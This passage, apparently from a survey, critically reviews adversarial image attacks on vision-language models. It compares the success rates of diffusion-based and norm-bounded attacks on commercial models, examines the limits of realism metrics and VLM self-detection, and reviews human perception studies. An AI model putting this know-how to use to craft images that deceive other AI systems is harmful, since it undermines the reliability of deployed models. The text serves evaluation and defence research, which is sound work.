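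| Attack | Type | MiniGPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | Norm-bounded | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 29.1% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| M-Attack | Norm-bounded | 82.4% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 77.9% | 12.4% |
| FOA | Norm-bounded | 84.7% | 75.8% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 14.6% |
| PSI | Diffusion | 85.1% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 81.4% | 21.8% |

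AdvDiffVLM beat the older AttackVLM on every victim model, but M-Attack and FOA succeeded about five to six times as often as AdvDiffVLM on GPT-5, Gemini and Grok-4. PSI had the highest success rate on every model, though its lead was small on most. Yao and colleagues report some rates as low as 0.1%, which suggests they tested about 1,000 images per attack. At that sample size, PSI's leads over FOA of 2.8 points on GPT-5, 2.3 on Gemini and 1.4 on Grok-4 are below two standard errors, while its 7.2-point lead on Claude 3.5 is about four.

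PSI also outperformed FOA on a BLIP-2 model whose encoder was adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes, succeeding on 64.3% of images against FOA's 54.4%. Excluding answers that mention tampering widens PSI's lead on GPT-5 to about 6 points.

An experiment in the PSI paper shows that little of the attack's success rate depends on diffusion. Yao and colleagues removed the diffusion model and ran the rest of PSI as a norm-bounded attack at 16/255, which still succeeded on 75.5% of pictures against GPT-5. When they kept the diffusion model but dropped the changing regions, the rate fell to 22.8%.

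### Newer victims and stricter rules

Wang, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison in May 2026 on newer commercial models, using 1,000 image pairs from the same two collections. They ran the earlier attacks at their published settings and added their own norm-bounded attack, PRAF-Attack, which starts from a coarse version of the target image, sharpens it in stages and matches features from the encoders' middle layers as well as the last one. A language model again rated how similar the two descriptions were, but an attack now counted as a success only if the rating was above 0.5.

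| Attack | Type | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 29.1% | 11.6% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| M-Attack | Norm-bounded | 68.1% | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| FOA | Norm-bounded | 71.2% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 50.7% | 59.1% |
| PRAF-Attack | Norm-bounded | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

AdvDiffVLM did worse than M-Attack and FOA on every model, including six open ones not shown in the table. It beat two other norm-bounded attacks, Chain-of-Attack and AnyAttack, which reached at most 1% on any commercial model.

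Newer models were not always harder to fool. GPT-5.4 resisted all four attacks better than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 was slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6. These rates are all for models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced.

Raising the success threshold lowers AdvDiffVLM's success rate proportionally more than those of the other attacks. When Wang, Ma and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, AdvDiffVLM's rate on GPT-4o fell by almost half, from 29.1% to 15.7%. FOA's fell by about a quarter, from 71.2% to 52.4%, and PRAF-Attack's by an eighth. Many of AdvDiffVLM's successes therefore pass only the lower threshold, sharing the target's subject but little else.

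The claim that norm-bounded attacks transfer better than AdvDiffVLM applies only to attacks with a bound of 16/255, because a smaller bound can reverse the order. When Wang, Luo and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with 100 image-text pairs, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 12%, while M-Attack succeeded on 4% at a bound of 8/255 and 47% at 16/255. M-Attack also ran for 300 iterations at the larger bound, compared with 100 at the smaller one. On Claude 3.5, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 9% and M-Attack on 7% at 16/255, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 pairs.

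Attackers can also use diffusion models without any gradient steering. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, identifies IDEATOR as the strongest paper on transfer between VLMs, and IDEATOR uses the diffusion model only to generate images. However, IDEATOR is designed to elicit harmful answers, so its success rates do not measure how often VLMs falsely describe a given photograph.

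AdvDiffVLM matched or beat the best norm-bounded attacks in 2024, but by 2026 it was far behind them. PSI brought diffusion-based attacks back to about the level of FOA, with a real advantage on Claude 3.5. Norm-bounded attacks have probably moved ahead again since. PSI beat FOA by 3 points on GPT-5, while PRAF-Attack beat FOA by 33 points on GPT-5.4. But Wang, Ma and colleagues tested neither PSI nor AGD. PRAF-Attack also used five surrogates, two of them from outside the CLIP family, while PSI used three. A direct comparison would have to give both attacks the same surrogates.

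## What do automatic measures of realism show?

An attack with no pixel bound could succeed almost every time by replacing the photograph with the target image, so success rates mean little unless someone also checks the pictures. Most papers rely on automatic scores, which measure how close the picture is to the source image and, separately, whether it looks natural to someone who has never seen the source.

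An image can look natural without staying close to its source, and vice versa. In *Latent Magic*, Zheng (2023) ran DiffAttack's public code on a photograph with a vegetable in the middle. The output showed a very different vegetable, and a watermark in the background had disappeared, but someone who had not seen the original might notice nothing wrong. Conversely, a photograph under a thin layer of static stays close to its source but doesn't look natural.

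| Score | What it compares | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Each picture with its source, by local pixel patterns | Higher, up to 1 |
| LPIPS | Each picture with its source, by a neural network's features | Lower, down to 0 |
| BRISQUE | Each picture with the usual statistics of photographs | Lower, usually between 0 and 100 |
| FID | A whole set of pictures with a set of real photographs | Lower, down to 0 |

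### Closeness to the source: SSIM and LPIPS

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM, short for structural similarity, around the idea that people mainly notice changes in the structure of a picture. SSIM slides a small window over the source $x$ and the altered picture $y$. In each position it compares their mean brightness $\mu$, their contrast (the standard deviation $\sigma$) and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when the two patterns rise and fall together:

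$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\;\cdot\;\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} .$$

The constants $C_1\approx 6.5$ and $C_2\approx 58.5$ keep the ratio stable in flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows. Wang, Bovik and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with the same mean squared pixel error. The photograph scored 0.99 after a uniform change in brightness and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression.

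SSIM handles added noise sensibly, because it penalizes noise more in smooth regions, where people notice it more easily. If an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels and leaves the mean unchanged, SSIM falls to about 0.40 in a patch of sky where the source image has a standard deviation of only 2 levels. In foliage with a standard deviation of 40 levels, it stays at 0.97.

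Diffusion models cause a different problem because they redraw texture. If the model replaces the foliage with different leaves of the same brightness and contrast, the covariance drops to about zero and SSIM falls to 0.02, although few people would notice the change. Wang, Bovik and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 compressed pictures, and compression doesn't redraw texture. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods that disguise faces, describes SSIM as a poor match for human perception when the changes are large or a generative adversarial network made the picture.

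LPIPS tolerates this kind of change better. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, passed both pictures through a network trained to classify photographs, and compared what happened inside it. With $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for the source's features at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, scaled to length 1, and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ for the altered picture's features, the distance is

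$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements. Participants saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original.

Guessing would agree with these choices 50% of the time. SSIM agreed 63.1% of the time, and three standard networks agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between SSIM and people.

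The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of a 224 by 224 picture. Zhang and colleagues kept them small so that participants would judge low-level similarity instead of meaning. The participants therefore never judged whether a whole scene still made sense, and a faint giraffe pattern on a shoe may add little to the LPIPS distance.

LPIPS also relies on a neural network, which an attacker can fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested small changes designed to reverse a score's ranking of two distorted pictures. One attack reversed the ranking on 82% of samples for a version of LPIPS and on 18% for SSIM. Attacks on VLMs don't target LPIPS directly, so they probably distort its scores much less.

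### Looking natural without the source: BRISQUE and FID

BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to an original. It subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding pixels from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In undistorted photographs, the resulting values follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and noise, blur and compression change its shape. A regression model computes the score from the curve's shape.

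BRISQUE's model was trained on human ratings of pictures with known distortions. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, states in its documentation that a picture must have at least one of these distortions, such as compression, blur or noise. A sharp picture of a shoe with giraffe markings has none of them. BRISQUE can therefore detect static that an attack leaves behind, but it may give a good score to an implausible object with clean texture.

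*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, to evaluate image generators. FID passes two sets of pictures through Inception, an image classifier, and records 2,048 numbers for each picture. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the two:

$$\text{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

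FID does not compare each adversarial image with its source. An attack that replaced every photograph with a different ordinary photograph could get a good FID without preserving anything from the originals.

FID also depends on sample size. Its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and attack papers usually estimate it from 1,000 images. The resulting errors bias the score, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes this bias as substantial when there are many features. In tests on medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) increased the sample size twentyfold while keeping the same generator and real data, and the mean FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3.

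The bias in FID also differs between generators. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) compared two generators with identical architectures, and their ranking reversed as the number of pictures changed. A small FID gap between two attacks is therefore weak evidence, even when both papers used 1,000 pictures.

A quality score is also hard to interpret without a success rate. In Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack tests, PerC-AL, an attack that hides its changes in colour, had an FID of 58.2, close to the 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. But it lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers only from 89.4% to 86.8%, so it had changed little of what they relied on.

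Zheng also argues that an attack using Inception as its surrogate corrupts the features that FID compares, so FID no longer measures what people see. Zheng extends this objection to other neural-network scores, including LPIPS, arguing that adversarial pictures lie outside the networks' training data. Zheng offers no experiment to support this argument. Yao and colleagues cite it as their reason for omitting FID when they evaluate PSI, but they still report LPIPS, to which the same objection applies.

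### Where the scores disagree

Guo and colleagues report all four scores for AdvDiffVLM and its competitors. SSA-Ens and SIA-Ens are two of the norm-bounded attacks.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-Ens | 0.669 | 0.332 | 110.5 | 66.89 |
| SIA-Ens | 0.693 | 0.299 | 117.3 | 55.61 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.652 | 0.307 | 115.5 | 14.61 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 0.699 | 0.293 | 107.4 | 32.96 |

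AdvDiffVLM has the best SSIM, LPIPS and FID, but its leads are small. Its LPIPS is 0.293, about 2% lower than SIA-Ens's 0.299. Guo and colleagues call AdvDiffVLM's results significantly better than the rest, but the table gives no margins of error. By SSIM and LPIPS, which measure closeness to the source image, AdvDiffVLM's images are about as far from their sources as those of the best norm-bounded attack.

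BRISQUE separates the attacks much more clearly, but it favours AdvDiffuser. Guo and colleagues describe that lead as marginal, although AdvDiffuser's score is less than half of AdvDiffVLM's. They explain that BRISQUE responds to blur, noise and colour changes, which AdvDiffuser mostly avoids even though it visibly alters the background. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes AdvDiffVLM's BRISQUE lead over the norm-bounded attacks less convincing, because the score could miss altered backgrounds in AdvDiffVLM's images too.

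The test of AdvDiffVLM's mask shows the same pattern. After one pass, the mask hid features of the target that were plainly visible without it, but BRISQUE hardly changed (16.92 without the mask and 16.80 with it). FID improved from 111.9 to 96.1. The remaining nine passes roughly doubled BRISQUE to 32.96, so they probably added noise or other artefacts.

FID and BRISQUE can also rank norm-bounded attacks differently. SSA-Ens had the second-best FID in the comparison, but its BRISQUE was worse than that of every SIA and diffusion-based attack. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because individual measures can give conflicting results on adversarial pictures.

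PSI's results separate the two properties more clearly. Yao and colleagues reported BRISQUE and LPIPS scores and also tested PSI with some of its parts removed.

| Attack | Type | BRISQUE | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | Norm-bounded | 68.32 | 0.478 |
| FOA | Norm-bounded | 50.37 | 0.217 |
| M-Attack | Norm-bounded | 47.68 | 0.209 |
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 22.59 | 0.214 |
| PSI | Diffusion | 22.14 | 0.192 |
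| PSI without the recorded noise | Diffusion | 23.60 | 0.241 |
| PSI without diffusion | Norm-bounded | 51.49 | not reported |

Yao and colleagues call their use of the recorded noise source-aware denoising. Removing it raised LPIPS by about a quarter, from 0.192 to 0.241, while BRISQUE moved by only 1.5 points. Without the recorded noise, the diffusion model still produced images with normal-looking texture, but they were less similar to the source.

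Removing the diffusion model raised BRISQUE from 22.14 to 51.49. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that diffusion reduces visible noise. But diffusion doesn't generally make images closer to their sources, because AdvDiffVLM and M-Attack have almost the same LPIPS.

AdvDiffVLM scored better in PSI's table than in Guo and colleagues' own, with a BRISQUE of 22.59 instead of 32.96 and an LPIPS of 0.214 instead of 0.293. Both papers drew photographs from the same competition, but they used different surrogates and target images and may have computed the scores differently, so only scores from the same table are comparable.

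Neither paper reports BRISQUE for the unaltered photographs, so the tables don't show how close a score of 22 is to normal. They also lack a row for photographs that went through the diffusion model with no attack signal, which would show how much of the damage comes from the attack. Zheng used this kind of baseline for SSIM, because Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder slightly change a picture even without an attack.

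### Does the victim's answer mention tampering?

Yao and colleagues also use VLMs as judges. For their stealthy attack success rate (S-ASR), GPT-4o first checks the victim model's description of the adversarial image for any hint of manipulation, such as "noise pattern", "overlay", "artifact", "adversarial", "perturbed" or "tampered". If it finds one, the attack scores zero. Otherwise GPT-4o rates how well the description matches the target, as it does for the ordinary success rate.

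On GPT-5, PSI had an S-ASR of 62.8% and FOA 56.5%, a gap of nearly three standard errors if each attack had about 1,000 pictures. PSI's lead in ordinary success was only 2.8 points, so most of the S-ASR gap comes from GPT-5 remarking on tampering less often. It made no such remark on about 80% of PSI's successful pictures and 75% of FOA's. On Claude 3.5, the shares were 70% for PSI and 71% for FOA.

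Removing the recorded noise raised PSI's ordinary success rate on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered S-ASR to 57.0%. BRISQUE barely reflected this loss.

S-ASR measures whether someone who reads only the model's answer would get a warning, which is useful for an automated system whose users never see the picture. It is weak evidence about how the picture looks. A 30-word description could omit odd texture that the model detected. The rule may also reject innocent answers, such as a caption about a museum artifact or a poster with a text overlay, and the paper doesn't report how often descriptions of unaltered photographs fail it. S-ASR also counts only successful attacks, so a weak attack scores low even if its pictures look clean. AdvDiffVLM, for example, reached only 8.9% on GPT-5.

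### Can a VLM spot the attack when asked?

In the other test, Yao and colleagues asked four commercial VLMs whether a picture was adversarial. The prompt told each model to act as a judge, look for pixel artefacts and physical implausibility, and give a probability of manipulation. A picture counted as adversarial if that probability was above 0.8. The table shows the share of pictures each model detected.

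| Pictures | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 82% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 93% | 96% | 91% | 1% |
| AttackVLM | 94% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 97% | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| AnyAttack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| FOA | 100% | 99% | 96% | 0% |

PSI escaped detection more often than any other attack, but GPT-5 still flagged 82% of its pictures. When Yao and colleagues only asked for a description, GPT-5 usually reported the target without comment. So a model can miss an attack in ordinary use and still flag the same kind of picture when asked about manipulation.

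Low BRISQUE scores also did little to keep diffusion-generated pictures from being flagged. AdvDiffVLM and PSI have nearly the same BRISQUE, but GPT-5 flagged 93% of AdvDiffVLM's pictures, about the same share as for AttackVLM, whose BRISQUE was higher, at 53.93.

Yao and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on unaltered pictures for all four models, meaning that the models classified every one as clean and raised no false alarms. The paper does not give the number of pictures. With 100 pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%.

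The difference matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 uploaded pictures are adversarial, a detector that finds 82% of them and has a 3% false-alarm rate would flag 82 attacks and about 3,000 ordinary pictures.

Claude 3.5's perfect score on unaltered pictures means very little, because a model that calls every picture clean would get the same score. It flagged at most 4% of the pictures from any attack except AnyAttack. Yao and colleagues show a case where it missed noise that people can easily see, and they suggest that it gains robustness by ignoring fine detail. It may also have flagged few pictures because it rarely gave probabilities above 0.8. Comparing its probabilities for clean and attacked pictures at several thresholds would show whether it could tell them apart.

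The threshold may affect PSI's result too. The prompt lets a model answer "uncertain" for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8, and Yao and colleagues don't explain how they counted those answers. If they counted them as misses, GPT-5 may have answered "uncertain" for some of the 18% of PSI pictures it failed to flag. They also tried only one prompt, and a different one could change all of these rates.

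The models reported scene-level mistakes in PSI's pictures, and Yao and colleagues conclude from these that the attack often sacrifices the coherence of the scene. However, the prompt had told the models to check perspective, lighting and texture, so their answers may partly repeat its checklist.

The attack may also have caused some of these negative judgments by changing what the models detected in the pictures. If PSI makes a model detect a giraffe on a shoe, it is reasonable for the model to label the scene implausible, even if a person sees only a shoe with slightly odd markings. People would need to judge the same pictures to separate the two explanations.

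## Can people tell that the picture was altered, and do they still see its original subject?

An adversarial image can fail because people notice the alteration. It can also fail because they see the attacker's target in it, which makes the victim model's description at least partly right. The most thorough human study of unrestricted adversarial images, by Fazlija and colleagues, tested only whether people notice an alteration. It used attacks on image classifiers, so its results apply only indirectly to attacks on vision-language models.

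### How SCOOTER collected its ratings

Fazlija and colleagues ran one experiment per attack. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and invited about 600 people who had reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Only 346 completed valid sets of ratings. Most of the others failed one of two checks at the start:

- **Colour vision.** Participants had to read digits hidden in patterns of coloured dots, and one mistake in five ended the session. Many who failed had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so the check also removed inattentive people.
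- **Comprehension.** Participants saw six pairs of photographs and had to pick the altered one in at least five. Fazlija and colleagues had made these alterations by hand in a photo editor, so that the check would not favour any particular attack.

Each remaining participant rated 106 pictures, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from 2,966 that the researchers had cleared of watermarks, filters and other visible edits. Another fifty were pictures that one attack had used to fool the classifier. The other six were attention checks, of which three were heavily corrupted and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who missed two of the six.

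Participants were more likely to notice alterations than someone scrolling past the same pictures would be. They knew from the study's title that it was testing how well they could spot modified images, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues used the ratings from their first three experiments, which had 61 to 74 participants each, to decide how many participants an experiment needed. For each attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and averaged each group's ratings. The averages for real photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.04, so they chose 50 participants. In the most variable experiment, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. Since the choice of raters alone could move the score of real photographs by almost 0.2, they treated any gap up to 0.2 as no practical difference.

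The simulation makes the averages look steadier than they are. Two random groups of 50 out of 61 people share about 41 members, so their averages have to be similar. If no one appeared twice in a group, correcting for the overlap raises the standard deviation to about 0.06, which is still small compared with the gaps the study found.

### Why "no difference found" is not enough

Most experiments look for a difference, but an attacker who claims that people can't spot the alterations has to show that there isn't one. Suppose a small study finds that real photographs score 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The gap is only 1.25 standard errors, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the altered pictures could still score a full point lower. Any attack can produce a non-significant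 difference if the study has few enough participants.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. With $\Delta=\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}$ for the gap between the average ratings, Fazlija and colleagues start from the assumption that the gap is too large in one direction or the other:

$$\Delta<-0.2\quad\text{or}\quad\Delta>0.2 .$$

An attack passes only if the ratings rule out both possibilities, each at the 5% level, which means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail. A study with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13.

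To show that people can see the alterations, a study needs a confidence interval that lies entirely outside the tolerance. Failing an equivalence test isn't enough, because a study with too few participants would also fail.

### Ratings for the six attacks

Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours chosen regions with a colourisation model, and Natural Color Fool gives each region a colour that is common for that kind of object. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP samples from a diffusion model adapted to stay near the source picture. The attacked model was a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255.

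| Attack | Type | Success on classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 |

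None of the attacks passed. Even AdvPP, which fooled the classifier on only one picture in twelve, had a gap more than five times the tolerance of 0.2. The p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for every attack, so the gaps were clearly larger than the tolerance and the failures were not due to too few participants.

Using a diffusion model did not guarantee a less visible change. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. Fazlija and colleagues looked through the pictures and found that DiffAttack often made textures too smooth and garbled any writing. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds, while ACA produced effectively new pictures that only vaguely resembled the source.

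The real photographs also scored lower in the ACA and AdvPP experiments. Participants in these experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others, and seem to have become suspicious of all the images. An attack's rating therefore needs to be compared with the rating of real photographs in the same experiment.

The pictures probably looked worse because the attacks targeted a classifier that already resists small changes, so they had to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues wanted this harder test, but the same attacks might leave fainter traces against an ordinary classifier.

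### Can GPT-4o or an automatic score replace the participants?

A full study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, at no more than about $5 per attack. It rated one picture at a time on the same scale as the participants, with guidelines based on their instructions. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real, and 89% to 95% of the pictures from SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

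GPT-4o was least reliable on the attack that people found hardest to spot. It gave AdvPP's pictures an average score of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. If GPT-4o rejects an attack's pictures, people will probably reject them too, but its acceptance is weak evidence that people would accept them.

Automatic quality scores did worse. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into a ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people gave it the lowest ratings. On one of the eight, a metric related to FID, Natural Color Fool scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865 (lower is better). Sample size may explain part of the disagreement with human ratings, because such distances tend to be higher for small samples, and AdvPP had 241 successful pictures while Natural Color Fool had about 2,700.

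Comparing scores and ratings picture by picture avoids this problem, but the agreement was still poor. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores that compare a picture with its source, including SSIM and LPIPS. For the three diffusion-based attacks, the best of the 15 had rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.27, 0.10 and 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### An attack optimised for transfer

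All six attacks were white-box, meaning they built their pictures directly against the victim model. Fazlija and colleagues therefore ran a seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, on GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that builds each picture against a group of other classifiers. It stops as soon as the picture fools a separate set of test models, which keeps the change small.

Only 108 of the 2,966 pictures (3.6%) fooled the resistant ResNet-50. Participants rated those 108 at −0.52 on average and real photographs at 0.49. The gap of 1.0 was close to AdvPP's, and the attack failed the equivalence test.

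The two p-values from this test imply a standard error of about 0.21 for the gap, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.4, so people clearly saw a difference. But an interval that wide would not fit between −0.2 and 0.2 even if the measured gap were zero. An invisible attack would probably give a narrower interval, because some of the spread comes from participants differing in how well they spot alterations. Fazlija and colleagues chose 50 participants because average ratings were stable at that number, but that doesn't show that 50 are enough for an invisible attack to pass the test.

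For the original six attacks, they also counted how many of four other classifiers each picture fooled. The rank correlation between that count and the picture's human rating was between −0.16 and 0.08, so pictures that fooled more classifiers looked about as altered as those that fooled fewer.

### What is known about pictures made to fool VLMs

No human study of pictures from AdvDiffVLM, AGD or PSI appears to have been published. The papers that introduced these methods rely on automatic scores and selected examples. Yao and colleagues also use VLMs as judges, and they credit PSI with "superior imperceptibility to humans" without testing it on people.

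The outcome of such a study is hard to predict from SCOOTER. A targeted attack on a VLM has to add new content to the picture, which may be easier to see than a change that only makes a classifier mislabel it. On the other hand, the attacked VLMs had not been trained to resist pixel changes. SCOOTER's participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 29, and disproportionately South African.

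ACA can be roughly compared with AGD and AdvDiffVLM, because Xia and colleagues measured all three. In their BLIP-2 experiment, the LPIPS distance from the source was 0.45 for ACA, 0.37 for AdvDiffVLM and 0.09 for AGD. LPIPS poorly predicts which of one attack's pictures people will find suspicious, but a fivefold difference between two attacks could still be informative. AGD's pictures would probably look less altered than ACA's did. There is less reason to expect an improvement from AdvDiffVLM.

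The closest human evidence on attacks against VLMs is for norm-bounded attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack. In one of its two small studies, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures as altered or clean. They identified 42% of the altered pictures at a bound of 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at the smaller bound, which suggests that they were guessing more.

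In the other study, ten participants each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants chose 84% of AnyAttack's pictures, 54% of SSA-CWA's and about 30% each for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because they had to choose half the pictures, the four rates had to average 50%, so the rates rank the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is. Adding a diffusion-based attack to the study would at least show where it ranks.

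### When the target itself becomes visible

SCOOTER's participants never had to name what a picture showed. A flawless photomontage could pass as real in such a study even if it plainly showed the target. Whether a picture looks altered and whether it shows the target are separate matters, which gives four possible outcomes when a VLM reports the target:

| | People see only the source subject | People also see the target |
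|---|---|---|
| Picture looks real | The model is wrong and people suspect nothing | The model correctly describes a convincing edit |
| Picture looks altered | The model is wrong, but people have a warning | The model is partly right about a visible blend |

Only the left-hand column contains adversarial images. Fazlija and colleagues likewise define an attack as successful only if the model's label differs from the one most people give the altered picture.

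The success rules in VLM papers do not separate fooling a model from getting it to describe accurately what is in the picture. Guo and colleagues count any description that includes the target's main object, even if people can see that object too. Yao and colleagues tell their GPT-4o judge that a description with extra information may still score high if that information does not contradict the target. "A shoe with a giraffe pattern" might therefore count as a success for a giraffe target, even if it is an accurate description.

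Xia and colleagues draw a red box around the target, a motorcycle, in an AdvDiffVLM picture and call the motorcycle easily detectable. This is one picture, chosen by the developers of a competing method, and the box shows readers where to look. In the purified version they also show, the motorcycle is still visible, but the attack no longer works. If the visible motorcycle had been the only reason for the victim model's answer, the model should have kept reporting it, so a less visible signal probably contributed as well in this example.

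An example from Guo and colleagues is more ambiguous. They gave five VLMs a picture altered to make them describe a smiling man holding two plates of food. All five described food and four mentioned a man, but the details differed. MiniGPT-4 reported a platter, while Img2LLM reported an apple and a basket with a crab in it. The picture may contain vague shapes that each model interprets differently, and people might see a plate there too. Or the models could be responding to features that people don't notice.

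The clearest PSI example is the shoe with giraffe-like markings, but Yao and colleagues amplified the change to make the markings visible. The example is good evidence that PSI adds content from the target. It doesn't show that people would see a giraffe, or even a pattern, at normal strength. A shoe with faint markings is still a shoe, so a victim model's output is wrong if it describes a giraffe standing in a field.

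PSI's doughnut failure belongs in the table's lower left cell because the visible shapes looked like doughnuts, not the Christmas tree that GPT-5 reported.

Norm-bounded attacks can make the target visible too. *VEAttack* (2025) shows pictures in which AnyAttack and FOA left recognisable outlines of fruit on a green leaf. These may be unusually bad cases, because the paper proposes a rival attack. But Yao and colleagues also describe a horse-like outline in an AnyAttack picture, and argue that its resemblance to a natural horse helped the picture transfer. If they are right, making the target more recognisable to people also helps the attack transfer, and some of what these papers count as transfer could be models correctly recognising a visible target.

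### A labelling test that would settle it

Researchers could find out by asking people to do the victim's task. A workable version would have four parts:

1. **Pictures.** Take 100 source–target pairs and keep every output of each attack, including the failures. Add the untouched source and a copy that went through the diffusion model with no attack signal. AdvDiffVLM without its mask would be a useful check, because its target features are plain to see and the test ought to detect them.
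2. **Description.** Show each participant only one version of any source, and ask for a description in the words used for the victim. Don't mention alterations or targets at this stage.
3. **Recognition.** Next, show a short list of objects and ask which ones appear in the picture. The list should contain the source subject, the target and a few targets from other pairs, which reveal how often people tick something that isn't there.
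4. **Realism.** Ask for a SCOOTER rating last, since the question would make people look for alterations.

The researchers would then apply the paper's success rule to the human descriptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim model reports the target on 80 of 100 pictures, and that people also report it on 25 of those 80. The attack would then have deceived the model on only 55 pictures. Repeating the calculation for a norm-bounded attack would show whether diffusion makes this problem better or worse.

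If ten people describe a picture and none mentions the target, up to 26% of viewers might still see it (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If none of sixty people mentioned it, that limit would be below 5%. Ten people per picture would still be enough to estimate an average over 100 pictures. At 30 seconds per description, that would take about eight hours of work for each version, or £75 at SCOOTER's rate of £9 an hour.

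When a target is faint, some people would mention it and others wouldn't, so researchers should report the share who do instead of a yes or no. If 30% of people mention a motorcycle in an AdvDiffVLM picture and every victim model does, the models are detecting something that is really in the picture, but more readily than people do. If no one mentions a giraffe in PSI's picture of a shoe but GPT-5 does, the attack has deceived the model.

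## Do these images survive defences better?

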